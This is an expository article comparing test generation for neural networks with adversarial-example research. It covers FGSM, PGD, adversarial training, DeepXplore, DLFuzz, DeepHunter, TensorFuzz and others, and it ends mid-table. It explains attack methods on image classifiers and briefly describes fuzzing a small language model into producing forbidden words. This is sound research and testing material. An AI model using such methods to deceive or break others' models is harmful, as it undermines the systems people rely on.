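# Test generation for neural networks and adversarial robustness research: how far they are the same work

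## What do software testers and attack researchers each do to a neural network?

Test generation for neural networks automatically produces inputs on which a trained network gives wrong answers. It is a branch of software engineering that dates from 2017, and its practitioners call the wrong answers bugs. Adversarial robustness research, a branch of machine learning and computer security, studies inputs deliberately altered so that a network errs while the correct answer stays the same. These inputs have been called adversarial examples since 2013. Researchers in both fields usually start with an input that the network handles correctly, change it, and check whether the network's answer changes. Most of their experiments use image classifiers.

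### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, a few per pixel, computes a score for every label in a fixed set, and returns the label with the highest score. Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ reduces the scores to one number, which is near zero when the network assigns almost all its confidence to $y$ and grows as confidence shifts to other labels.

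Training consists of many small changes to $\theta$ that lower the average loss over a set of labelled pictures. To choose each change, the training program computes a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The same calculation can hold $\theta$ fixed and treat the pixels as the variables. It then gives $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which has one slope per pixel value. These slopes show which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the network's answer worse.

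### Adversarial examples, 2013 to 2017

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ give a picture a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in their legal range. An exact solution is too hard to compute for a deep network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the label $l$. This found a successful, hard-to-see change for every sample they tried, and they called the changed images adversarial examples.

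A network's failures lie close to ordinary inputs, but random sampling seldom produces them. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

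Szegedy and colleagues assumed that an imperceptible change does not alter what a picture shows. Each altered picture therefore keeps the label of its seed, the correctly labelled input from which the search started, and nobody labels it separately.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much cheaper method. Their explanation begins with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Move every input by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. No single input has moved by more than $\epsilon$, but the shift grows with the number of inputs: with 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, it comes to 7.84. They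 proposed that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the gradient in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and takes one step. The altered picture stays inside the epsilon-ball, the set of all pictures in which no pixel differs from the seed picture by more than $\epsilon$. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", one network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

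FGSM has held up better than the linear explanation behind it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along straight lines through input space and found markedly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The linear explanation predicts almost none in the FGSM direction.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the stronger attack standard. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps in place of one large one:

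$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. Adding each change to the seed gives the perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions the attacker may produce. If a step takes the picture outside that set, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back. For an epsilon-ball, this means resetting any pixel that has changed too much to the nearest permitted value. The attacker starts at a random point in the ball and can repeat the whole run from other points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from sampling, and they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could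 exist.

Attacks also supply training material. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of two losses, one on the clean pictures and one on FGSM versions that they computed afresh against the current state of the network. Its error on FGSM examples came to 17.9%, against 89.4% for the same kind of network without this training. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%, so extra altered pictures alone do not account for the gain. Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training in its general form:

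$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each labelled picture drawn from the data distribution $D$, the inner maximum is the loss under the worst permitted change $\delta$, which the attacker tries to find. The trainer handles the outer minimum by choosing parameters that make this worst loss small on average. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. Their best networks kept 89% robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack) on MNIST, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A low value of the formula is a guarantee only for changes within $S$.

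### Testing without a specification

A tester of ordinary software compares what a program does with what its specification requires. Without a usable specification, it is difficult to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr, Harman and colleagues describe this difficulty in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, where an oracle is whatever tells the two apart. The problem is acute for neural networks because developers train them for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) observe in *DeepTest* that specifying a driving network would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. A labelled test set gives right answers only for pictures that somebody has already labelled, which excludes newly generated ones.

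Testers borrowed two substitutes from older software testing. One is metamorphic testing, which checks the relation between outputs without checking whether any single output is correct. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the sine function as an example. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 still knows that the sine of −1.3 must be its negative. Similarly, a driving network's steering angle should stay about the same when rain falls on the same stretch of road.

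DeepTest, the tool that Tian and colleagues built, applied changes such as blur, fog, rain, brightness and small rotations to road images, and fed the results to three networks from a public self-driving competition. Demanding identical steering angles would have flagged harmless variation, so they accepted an output when

$$(\hat{a}_i - a'_i)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is the human driver's angle for seed $i$, $a'_i$ is the network's angle for the altered image, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. A small $\lambda$ produces false alarms and a large one hides faults. They also left out changes such as a 30-degree rotation, after which the right angle may really be different. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) credits the approach with finding errors without several networks or manual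 labelling. More exactly, it needs no new labels, because the human angle for the seed is still in the formula. Apart from the tolerance, this is the assumption that Szegedy and colleagues had made in 2013: the altered input inherits the answer of its seed.

Differential testing drops that assumption. The tester runs several networks built for the same task on the same input, and if they disagree, at least one must be wrong. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to neural networks. The tool needs no label for a generated input, but it cannot detect an error that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought such errors unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. The 2013 results give some reason to doubt this. Of the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues made for one small MNIST network, 20.3% also fooled a smaller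 network of the same design, and 6.6% of those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one. Larger random noise fooled neither. The rates are modest, but separate networks evidently do not err independently.

### Neuron coverage

A tester can use an oracle to recognize a failed test, but not to judge when there have been enough tests. Software engineers have long used code coverage for that. In its simplest form, coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. Tests can't reveal a fault in a statement that none of them executes. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves for a single input value, which random tests will almost certainly miss.

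Code coverage does not transfer to networks, because nearly every input runs through the same code. Ten random inputs were enough for 100% code coverage on all fifteen networks that Pei and colleagues tested. They counted neurons instead, the small computing units that make up a network:

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

$N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs, $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ a threshold that the tester chooses. If a picture of a red car pushes five of a network's eight neurons above the threshold, coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all inputs" where its text means "at least one". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) uses "there exists" in its general definition of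 coverage. On the same ten inputs, neuron coverage stayed below 34% for every network, and below 2% for the three that classify ImageNet photographs.

The analogy treats a neuron as a piece of program logic. Pei and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red, and a fault that appears only when both are active, as in a picture of a clown. The example also shows a gap in the measure, because a portrait and a red car would together cover both neurons even if no test included a clown. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that random combinations of neurons respond to groups of pictures as meaningful as those for single neurons, which is evidence against interpreting neurons individually.

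Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. With $t = 0.75$, the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit-recognition networks. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) call neuron coverage too weak because a few training inputs can bring it to 100%, and propose finer criteria over pairs of features in adjacent layers.

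### What each community wanted

Tian and colleagues compare a network's failures to logic bugs. They compare repairing the network, by adding the failing inputs to the training data and perhaps changing its structure, to finding and patching a bug. Sun and colleagues want testing to help developers find bugs, measure robustness and compare networks in a safety argument. Huang and colleagues aim for certification, in which a manufacturer has to show an authority that a product behaves correctly, and they say attacks alone do not give clear enough evidence for it. All three groups want a procedure that an engineering team can follow and document.

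Attack researchers want to know how badly a model can behave. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give three reasons for the work: to defend against real adversaries, to measure worst-case behaviour, and to measure how far machine perception is from human perception. For the second, they calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. A determined attacker who finds no failure provides better evidence, but its value depends on how hard the attacker tried, and Carlini and colleagues report that most published defences were quickly broken by better attacks. They therefore ask for a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, even where nobody expects a real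 attack.

Only the first of those reasons involves an adversary, and a reliability engineer would recognise the second. Huang and colleagues keep the word "adversarial" for historical reasons and say that no adversary needs to be present. Sun and colleagues state that by "bugs" they mean adversarial examples.

Pei and colleagues distinguished testing from adversarial attacks more sharply in 2017, making two criticisms of adversarial examples. The first was low coverage. They found that adversarial inputs exercised only 52.3% of a network's logic, and that inputs from their tool, DeepXplore, covered on average 33.2% more neurons than the same number of adversarial ones. But DeepXplore should score higher by design, because it follows the gradient of an objective that includes the output of a neuron not yet active. The adversarial inputs came from the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which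 is designed only to raise the loss. Low coverage is a fault in a set of tests if activating the uncovered neurons would reveal other kinds of failure, and the 52.3% figure doesn't show whether it would.

Their second complaint was that adversarial examples allow only tiny changes, because a person would have to check anything larger. This was a fair description of practice, and two years later Carlini and colleagues still wrote that most defences assume small changes. It is less convincing as a limit in principle, because the researcher chooses the set $S$. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malware author can change a program freely as long as it still does its harm. DeepXplore could darken a road scene until a network that had correctly turned left steered right, into a guardrail. But its lighting rule adds the same amount to every pixel, so the search can only make the whole image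 brighter or darker. An epsilon-ball around the same image limits the search to much smaller changes but lets each pixel change independently.

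## Is generating a test the same search as finding an adversarial example?

One formula describes both a darkened road scene and an attack inside an epsilon-ball. Let $f$ be the classifier under test, $x$ a seed, and $P(x)$ its perturbation set. The oracle $O$ returns the correct label of any input. Tester and attacker both look for

$$x' \in P(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq O(x')$$

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, set out nearly this form for software testers. They write an altered input as $t(x, p)$, where $t$ is a perturbation function and $p$ is a list of numbers that controls it, such as an amount to add to each pixel. A similarity constraint limits $p$ to values at which the altered input should keep its seed's label. Since nobody has $O$ for new pictures, the tester assumes that $O(x') = O(x)$ for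 every $x'$ in the perturbation set. A failing test is any permitted $p$ for which the network's label differs from the seed's. An epsilon-ball attack is the case in which $t(x, p) = x + p$ and no entry of $p$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in magnitude. Dunn and colleagues treat such changes as the most common form of test generation.

The formula does not specify a search method. Researchers can search the same perturbation set by following the gradient, trying random changes, or using a genetic algorithm.

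### An example with 100 pixels

The effects of the search and the set are easy to calculate separately for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier multiplies 60 pixel values by +0.1 and 40 by −0.1, adds the results to a constant, and gives the correct label whenever the total is above zero. The seed's total is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, pixel values may go outside their legal range.

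The gradient of this total is just the list of weights. An attacker who follows its sign lowers the 60 positively weighted pixels by $\epsilon$ and raises the other 40 by $\epsilon$, so every pixel takes $0.1\epsilon$ off the total:

$$100 \times 0.1 \times \epsilon = 10\epsilon, \quad \text{which reaches } 0.5 \text{ at } \epsilon = 0.05$$

Darkening the whole picture by $\delta$ lowers all the pixels alike. The two groups of weights now pull against each other:

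$$(60 \times 0.1 - 40 \times 0.1)\,\delta = 2\delta, \quad \text{which reaches } 0.5 \text{ at } \delta = 0.25$$

Random noise moves each pixel up or down by $\sigma$, independently and with equal probability. The effect on the total has mean zero and standard deviation $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} \times \sigma = \sigma$. This effect is approximately normal, so it falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean about 5% of the time. The noise therefore flips the label in roughly 5% of draws when $1.645\sigma = 0.5$, or $\sigma \approx 0.30$.

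The gap between 0.05 and 0.25 comes from the perturbation set. DeepXplore's lighting rule also uses the gradient, but it averages the slopes over all the pixels and brightens or darkens the whole picture according to the sign of the average. Here the average slope is positive, so the tool would darken the picture and find the error at 0.25, the smallest uniform change that causes it.

The gap between 0.05 and 0.30 comes from the search, because gradient signs and random signs both pick points from the same epsilon-ball. At 0.10 per pixel, twice the change needed with gradient signs, random signs flip the label about once in 3.5 million draws. A good search helps far less in the lighting set, which has only two directions. If the classifier had 50 positive and 50 negative weights, darkening would leave the total unchanged at any strength. A tester who varied only the lighting would then find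 no errors, even though an attacker could flip the label at 0.05 per pixel.

Deep networks are not linear, so these distances do not carry over to them, but the search and the perturbation set are still separate choices. A tool built by Dunn and colleagues illustrates this. It uses BigGAN, a generative network that turns random numbers and a requested class label into a picture of that class. The tool adds small amounts to the activations in the first six of the generator's 18 layers, because early layers mostly encode high-level features of the objects in the picture. Starting from no change, it follows the gradient, calculated back through both the classifier and the generator, until the classifier's label changes. This is an attacker's search, but the perturbation set includes changes to an object's shape, position or colour that an epsilon-ball of any ordinary size would exclude. These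 changes are less certain to preserve the correct label, though people still assigned about 80% of such pictures to the requested class.

### DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepHunter

Pei and colleagues start DeepXplore from a picture that several networks all assign to the same class $c$. Their program picks one network $F_j$ at random, picks a neuron $n$ that no test has yet activated, and changes the picture step by step to increase

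$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the confidence of network $k$ in class $c$, $f_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the terms. Lowering $F_j(x)[c]$ is an ordinary gradient attack on one network. Raising the other networks' confidence in $c$ is specific to differential testing. An attacker can still use an image that fools every network, but DeepXplore can detect an error only when the networks disagree.

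FGSM and PGD have no counterpart to DeepXplore's coverage term $f_n(x)$. Pei and colleagues included it because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same underlying fault. DeepXplore is closer to an attack in how it restricts perturbations. It adjusts the gradient before each step so that the image changes only in permitted ways, whereas PGD takes the step first and then projects the image back into the permitted set.

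Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, adapted the method to a single network. Their objective is

$$\sum_{i} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i} n_i$$

where $c$ is the network's confidence in the class it gave the seed, the $c_i$ are its confidences in the classes ranked just below (four of them by default), and the $n_i$ are the outputs of selected neurons (ten by default). With $\lambda = 0$ only the error term remains, and climbing its gradient is an attack: it lowers the original class and raises its nearest rivals. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the debt. They chose a gradient search because adversarial methods had proved fast, they offer a version that keeps only the gradient's sign, and they call the results "adversarial inputs".

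The coverage term is one of two remaining features of DLFuzz that a standard attack lacks, but its role is less clear than it appears from the formula. By default, DLFuzz selects neurons that earlier tests have activated often, and raising the output of a neuron that is already covered adds nothing directly to neuron coverage. Guo and colleagues hoped that such neurons would lead to unusual behaviour and activate others. They also tried selecting rarely activated neurons, neurons with large weights, and neurons near the activation threshold, and found that all four strategies performed about equally well.

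DLFuzz's other addition is to store altered pictures that raise coverage and are still close to the original. It later starts again from these pictures, so one original can lead to several failures. PGD can also produce several failures from one original, but by restarting from random points in the allowed ball around it.

The oracle also differs slightly from an attacker's. DLFuzz compares the network's label for the altered picture with its label for the original, so it needs no human label. When the two labels differ, the network may have been wrong about the original and right about the altered picture. An attacker who starts from correctly labelled seeds avoids this ambiguity.

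Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, did without the gradient. They adapted coverage-guided fuzzing, a standard way of finding faults in ordinary software. A fuzzer for ordinary programs alters input files at random, runs the program on them, and keeps the files that reach new code. DeepHunter does the same with batches of images and a coverage score for neurons:

1. It picks a batch from a pool, with a preference for batches that it has seldom used, and samples some of the images.
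2. It gives more attempts to images that still have room for change.
3. For each attempt it picks one of eight transformations at random, along with a random strength. Four of them alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four move pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation).
4. It rejects results that exceed a limit on image change, which differs from an epsilon-ball, and it allows only one pixel-moving transformation in an image's whole history.
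5. It runs the network and saves every image whose label has changed as a failure.
6. It groups the remaining new images into a batch and adds the batch to the pool if it raises the coverage score.

Adversarial attacks use the same kind of seed, perturbation set and inherited label as DeepHunter. Random search is also common in black-box attacks, where the attacker can query a network but cannot see its parameters and so cannot calculate a gradient directly. DeepHunter adds a coverage score, which it uses only to decide which images to keep.

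That decision had a large effect in one experiment. Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on ResNet-20, a network for small colour photographs, under six different coverage scores. With basic neuron coverage, the pool stopped growing after 24 batches. From then on, every new image was a single transformation away from an image already in the pool, and the run found no failures. With the other five scores, the runs each found between 6,100 and 7,900 failures. Coverage affected the search by determining which images the program kept as bases for further changes. All six runs used a coverage score, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping images at random would have worked as well.

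### Attacks as test generators

Some testing researchers took inputs from published attacks instead of building a generator. Ma and colleagues' 2018 DeepGauge paper proposed finer coverage scores. One of them divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts the sections that a set of tests reaches. Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy, which measures how far the activations for a new input differ from those for the training data. Both groups used the attacks to see how their scores respond to generated inputs. Besides FGSM, the attacks included JSMA, which changes only the pixels with the most influence on a chosen class, and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which treats the search for a small successful change as an optimisation problem.

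Huang and colleagues conclude in their survey that established attacks such as FGSM and JSMA are enough to generate tests for simple criteria, in which they include neuron coverage, its extensions and surprise coverage. They point to linear programming and other special methods for more complex criteria, such as those that Sun and colleagues defined over pairs of features.

This verdict summarizes practice and does not come from a controlled comparison. It also reflects how easy some of the criteria are to satisfy. If a handful of unaltered pictures can satisfy neuron coverage, that criterion hardly needs a special generator. Still, testers found attacks good enough when they needed inputs to test a network, which counts against a sharp division between the two kinds of search.

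### Searches that do not fit

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, looked for a different kind of failure, a numerical error in which the network outputs "not a number" (NaN). Computers return NaN for undefined calculations such as zero divided by zero. Goodfellow had also co-written the paper that introduced FGSM. They trained a digit classifier that deliberately included an unsafe calculation. The classifier reached 98% accuracy on held-out data, and no picture in MNIST triggered the error.

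TensorFuzz picks an earlier input, usually a recent one, and adds random noise. It then records the activations of one or more layers, often only the last or the one before it, and finds the closest set of activations it has stored. If the distance between the two sets exceeds a chosen threshold, the new input counts as new coverage and TensorFuzz keeps it. This search found a NaN in each of ten runs, while random search without coverage found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. The error was planted, so the experiment shows that the method can find such faults but doesn't measure how common they are.

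The common formula fits the search for NaNs badly, because the oracle works without a label. A NaN is wrong whatever the picture shows, so the tester has no reason to stay near a seed. Any array of the right size with legal pixel values is an acceptable test, including pure noise. Gradients are also hard to use because, as Odena and Goodfellow point out, there is no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary number is to a NaN, and without such a measure a gradient search has no objective. This obstacle is practical, since a tester who already suspected a particular logarithm could use the gradient to push its argument towards zero. A fuzzer can search without knowing which operation might fail.

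Another experiment with TensorFuzz is much closer to an attack. Odena and Goodfellow took a digit classifier that calculated with 32-bit numbers and cut its precision to 16 bits, as engineers do to make networks smaller and faster. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. They then restricted TensorFuzz to an epsilon-ball of radius 0.4 around each seed. For 70% of the seeds they tried, it found an image on which the two versions disagreed. Random search with the same number of alterations found none. The experiment starts from a seed and limits the perturbation as an attack does, but its oracle is disagreement between networks, as in DeepXplore. A gradient search should suit this task, because two nearly identical networks can disagree only close to a boundary between classes, and gradient attacks move towards those boundaries.

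They also applied TensorFuzz to a small language model trained on Shakespeare, one of the few cases outside images. The fuzzer changed the opening text one character at a time, looking for openings that led the model to produce a forbidden word. In 24 hours it got the model to produce six of ten forbidden words, while random search got one. It was no better than random search at making the model repeat a word, which both methods did. The oracle is a list of words, so again the test doesn't have to assume that an altered text has the same correct answer as its seed.

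Generative models raise a different difficulty. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on a collection of images. An encoder $E$ compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. Small changes to the pixels of a digit tend to look like static, whereas small changes to its latent vector tend to give another plausible digit. SINVAD encodes a seed $i_0$, makes a population of variants by adding random noise to the latent vector, and lets a genetic algorithm combine and alter them over many generations. The algorithm favours images $i$ with a low value of

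$$\mathrm{fitness}(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the label is unchanged} \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This search is almost the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013, to find the smallest change that alters the label, except that it measures distance between latent vectors and uses a genetic algorithm instead of a gradient-based optimiser. A variant that searches for a chosen wrong label is closer still. Kang and colleagues ran it 1,000 times for each pair of digits and used the share of successful runs to measure how easily the network confuses the pair. This share is an attack success rate. When they deliberately mixed up the labels of zeros and ones in the training data, it rose sooner than the error rate on ordinary test images.

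The generated image can no longer be assumed to have its seed's label. Kang and colleagues wanted images near the border between classes, and they present one that could be either a 4 or a 9. If the correct label is in doubt, whether $f(x') \neq O(x')$ has no definite answer, and the image is more useful for locating the border than for proving an error. In another experiment, they started from a random latent vector and changed it until the image reached a chosen level of surprise adequacy. The common formula doesn't cover this search, because it has no seed and doesn't aim for an error.

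These differences separate SINVAD from attacks inside an epsilon-ball, but not from attack research as a whole. Kang and colleagues themselves compare one use of the tool to adversarial examples, and they cite work from 2018 in which Song and colleagues built "unrestricted" adversarial examples with a generative model.

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that changes a model of the input instead of its pixels. It converts a handwritten digit into smooth curves, moves one of their control points, and redraws the digit. For a self-driving car in a simulator, it moves the points that define the road. Riccio and Tonella use "adversarial example" for an input made by changing raw data and "critical test scenario" for one made from a model of the domain. By their definition, DeepXplore produces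 adversarial examples.

DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not. For a digit $m$, let $\mathrm{eval}(m)$ be the network's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other, so that a positive value means a correct answer. For each pair $(m_1, m_2)$ the program minimises

$$f_2 = \begin{cases} \mathrm{eval}(m_1) \cdot \mathrm{eval}(m_2) & \text{if this is positive} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

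and at the same time maximises

$$f_1 = \mathrm{spars}(x, A) - k \cdot \mathrm{dist}(m_1, m_2)$$

Here $x$ is the pair, $A$ is an archive of the pairs found so far, and $\mathrm{spars}(x, A)$ is the distance from the pair to its nearest neighbour in the archive. Minimising $f_2$ moves the pair to the point where the network fails on one member but not the other. This resembles a gradient attack, which also reduces the network's preference for the correct label. Maximising $f_1$ favours pairs whose members resemble each other but differ from every pair already in the archive. The search therefore collects varied pairs that show where the network begins to fail, while an attack can stop at the first failure for each seed.

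Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz on two digit classifiers, one with 99.1% accuracy and one with 84.3%. They measured the average distance from each tool's failing digits to a standard printed digit. For DeepJanus the distance was 10.60 with the better classifier and 10.33 with the worse one, a statistically significant difference. For DLFuzz the distances were 9.89 and 9.98, and the difference was not significant. They concluded that DLFuzz cannot reliably distinguish a good classifier from a bad one by this measure. But DLFuzz changes its seeds so little that the distance from a printed digit depends mostly on the seeds. The comparison did not include the distance between each failure and its own seed, which would have been a fairer measure for such a tool.

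In the driving experiment, the common formula applies if $x$ is a road rather than a single image and $f$ is the whole drive. The test fails when the car leaves its lane. The camera image at each moment depends on how the network has steered so far. DLFuzz alters one stored image at a time, so Riccio and Tonella could not run it on this task. A gradient search would need gradients through the simulator as well as the network, whereas a genetic algorithm needs only the result of each drive.

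### The case for variety

Testers have also defended the distinction by pointing to the kinds of failures they look for. In *NPC*, which has the same first author as *DeepHunter*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) accept that testing and attacks both probe robustness by producing inputs that a network gets wrong. But they call attacks ad hoc and argue that an attack usually produces similar adversarial examples from one input, while a tester guided by coverage can find failures that arise from different parts of the network's decision logic. They present this as an expectation, not a result.

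Variety is a property of a set of failures, so the formula for a single failure leaves it out. It is easy to add. A tester can look for a whole set $T$ of failing inputs and maximise a score $D(T)$ for how much they differ:

$$\max_T \; D(T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq O(x') \ \text{ for every } x' \in T$$

with every $x'$ drawn from the perturbation set of some seed. In DeepXplore the part of $D$ falls to neuron coverage, and in DeepJanus to the distance between pairs in the archive. An attacker can add such a score too. For one experiment in *NPC*, Xie and colleagues themselves needed hundreds of varied sets of test images. They produced them with a tool by Harel-Canada and colleagues that adds a diversity term to the PGD and C&W attacks. The term did not guarantee variety. On ImageNet, all the adversarial examples from the tool belonged to a single class, and Xie and colleagues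 had to leave ImageNet out of the experiment.

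## Is the tester's threat model weaker, or only different?

Calling a test generator "weaker" than an attack could mean that its search is weaker, that its perturbation set is smaller, or that there is no adversary, and any one of these can be true without the others. A test generator can look like a feeble attack because it often searches at random, it makes familiar changes such as blur, and nobody is trying to do harm.

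Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The same is true of a claim that a network has passed its tests.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and may gain nothing from the opposite mistake. Most test generators accept any wrong label, which is the easier goal.

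A tester usually knows everything about the model, because the tester's own organisation built it. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to judge a defence against an attacker with the same knowledge, on the old principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. Test generation tools differ in how much of this knowledge they use. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, class DeepXplore and DLFuzz as white-box tools, which use the network's internals, and DeepJanus as a black-box tool. DeepHunter reads the neurons' activations but never calculates a gradient. These are choices about how to search, and the tester could change them.

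That leaves capability, meaning the changes a method is allowed to make.

### DeepHunter's limit on change

For a seed $s$ and an altered picture $s'$, Xie and colleagues accept the change if it satisfies

$$f(s,s') = \begin{cases} L_\infty \le 255 & \text{if } L_0 < \alpha \times \mathrm{size}(s) \\ L_\infty < \beta \times 255 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ, $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, $\mathrm{size}(s)$ is the number of pixels in the seed, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are rates between 0 and 1. If only a few pixels differ, they may differ by any amount. If many differ, each must stay within a fraction $\beta$ of the full range. The version of DeepHunter in MindSpore, Huawei's machine learning library, sets $\alpha$ to 0.02 and $\beta$ to 0.2. (Its code appears to swap the two cases, which would let a picture pass at any strength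 once many pixels have changed.)

With those settings, DeepHunter may change up to 20 pixels of a 32-by-32 photograph by any amount, or all 1,024 pixels by up to 50 levels out of 255. Attack researchers commonly allow changes of up to 8 levels on photographs of this size, so DeepHunter's rule accepts every picture in their epsilon-ball and many outside it. On MNIST, they usually allow 0.3 of the range, or about 76 levels, so DeepHunter is stricter there for changes that touch many pixels.

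Blurring a photograph can change pixels by more than the attacker's limit allows. A simple horizontal blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, so a pixel beside a sharp vertical edge changes by a third of the contrast across the edge. If that contrast is 120 levels, the pixel changes by 40. DeepHunter accepts this change, although it is five times the attacker's limit of 8.

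Shifts and rotations go further. If a picture contains an edge between black and white, shifting the picture by one pixel can change the pixels along the edge by the full 255 levels, almost 32 times the usual limit. DeepHunter's rule would reject many such pictures, because an edge that runs the height of the photograph already accounts for 3% of its pixels. The tool therefore exempts the movement itself from the rule, on the assumption that one moderate movement does not change the correct label. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues say they allow only one movement because, in their experience, repeated movements tend to produce invalid images.

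The tester's perturbation set is therefore not a subset of the attacker's. On small photographs the attacker's set is nearly a subset of the tester's, since DeepHunter would accept anything a standard attack could produce. But its search for faint pixel-by-pixel changes is weaker. It is very unlikely to generate the ones an attack would produce, because only one of its eight transformations, noise, changes pixels independently of one another, and it does so at random.

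### Rotations and translations

Whether random search is weaker also depends on the set. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked image classifiers using only rotations and translations. The pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the picture, moves to a new position $(u', v')$, where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

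The attacker chooses three numbers: the angle $\theta$, up to 30 degrees either way, and the two shifts $\delta u$ and $\delta v$, up to about 10% of the picture's size. That means 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues searched this set in several ways. They drew one transformation at random. They drew ten at random and kept the one on which the network did worst. They followed the gradient of the loss with respect to the three numbers for 200 steps from a random start. Finally they tried every point on a grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations for each picture. Ordinary networks of the period, trained in the usual way, kept these accuracies:

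| Data | Unaltered | One random | Worst of 10 random | Gradient | Grid |
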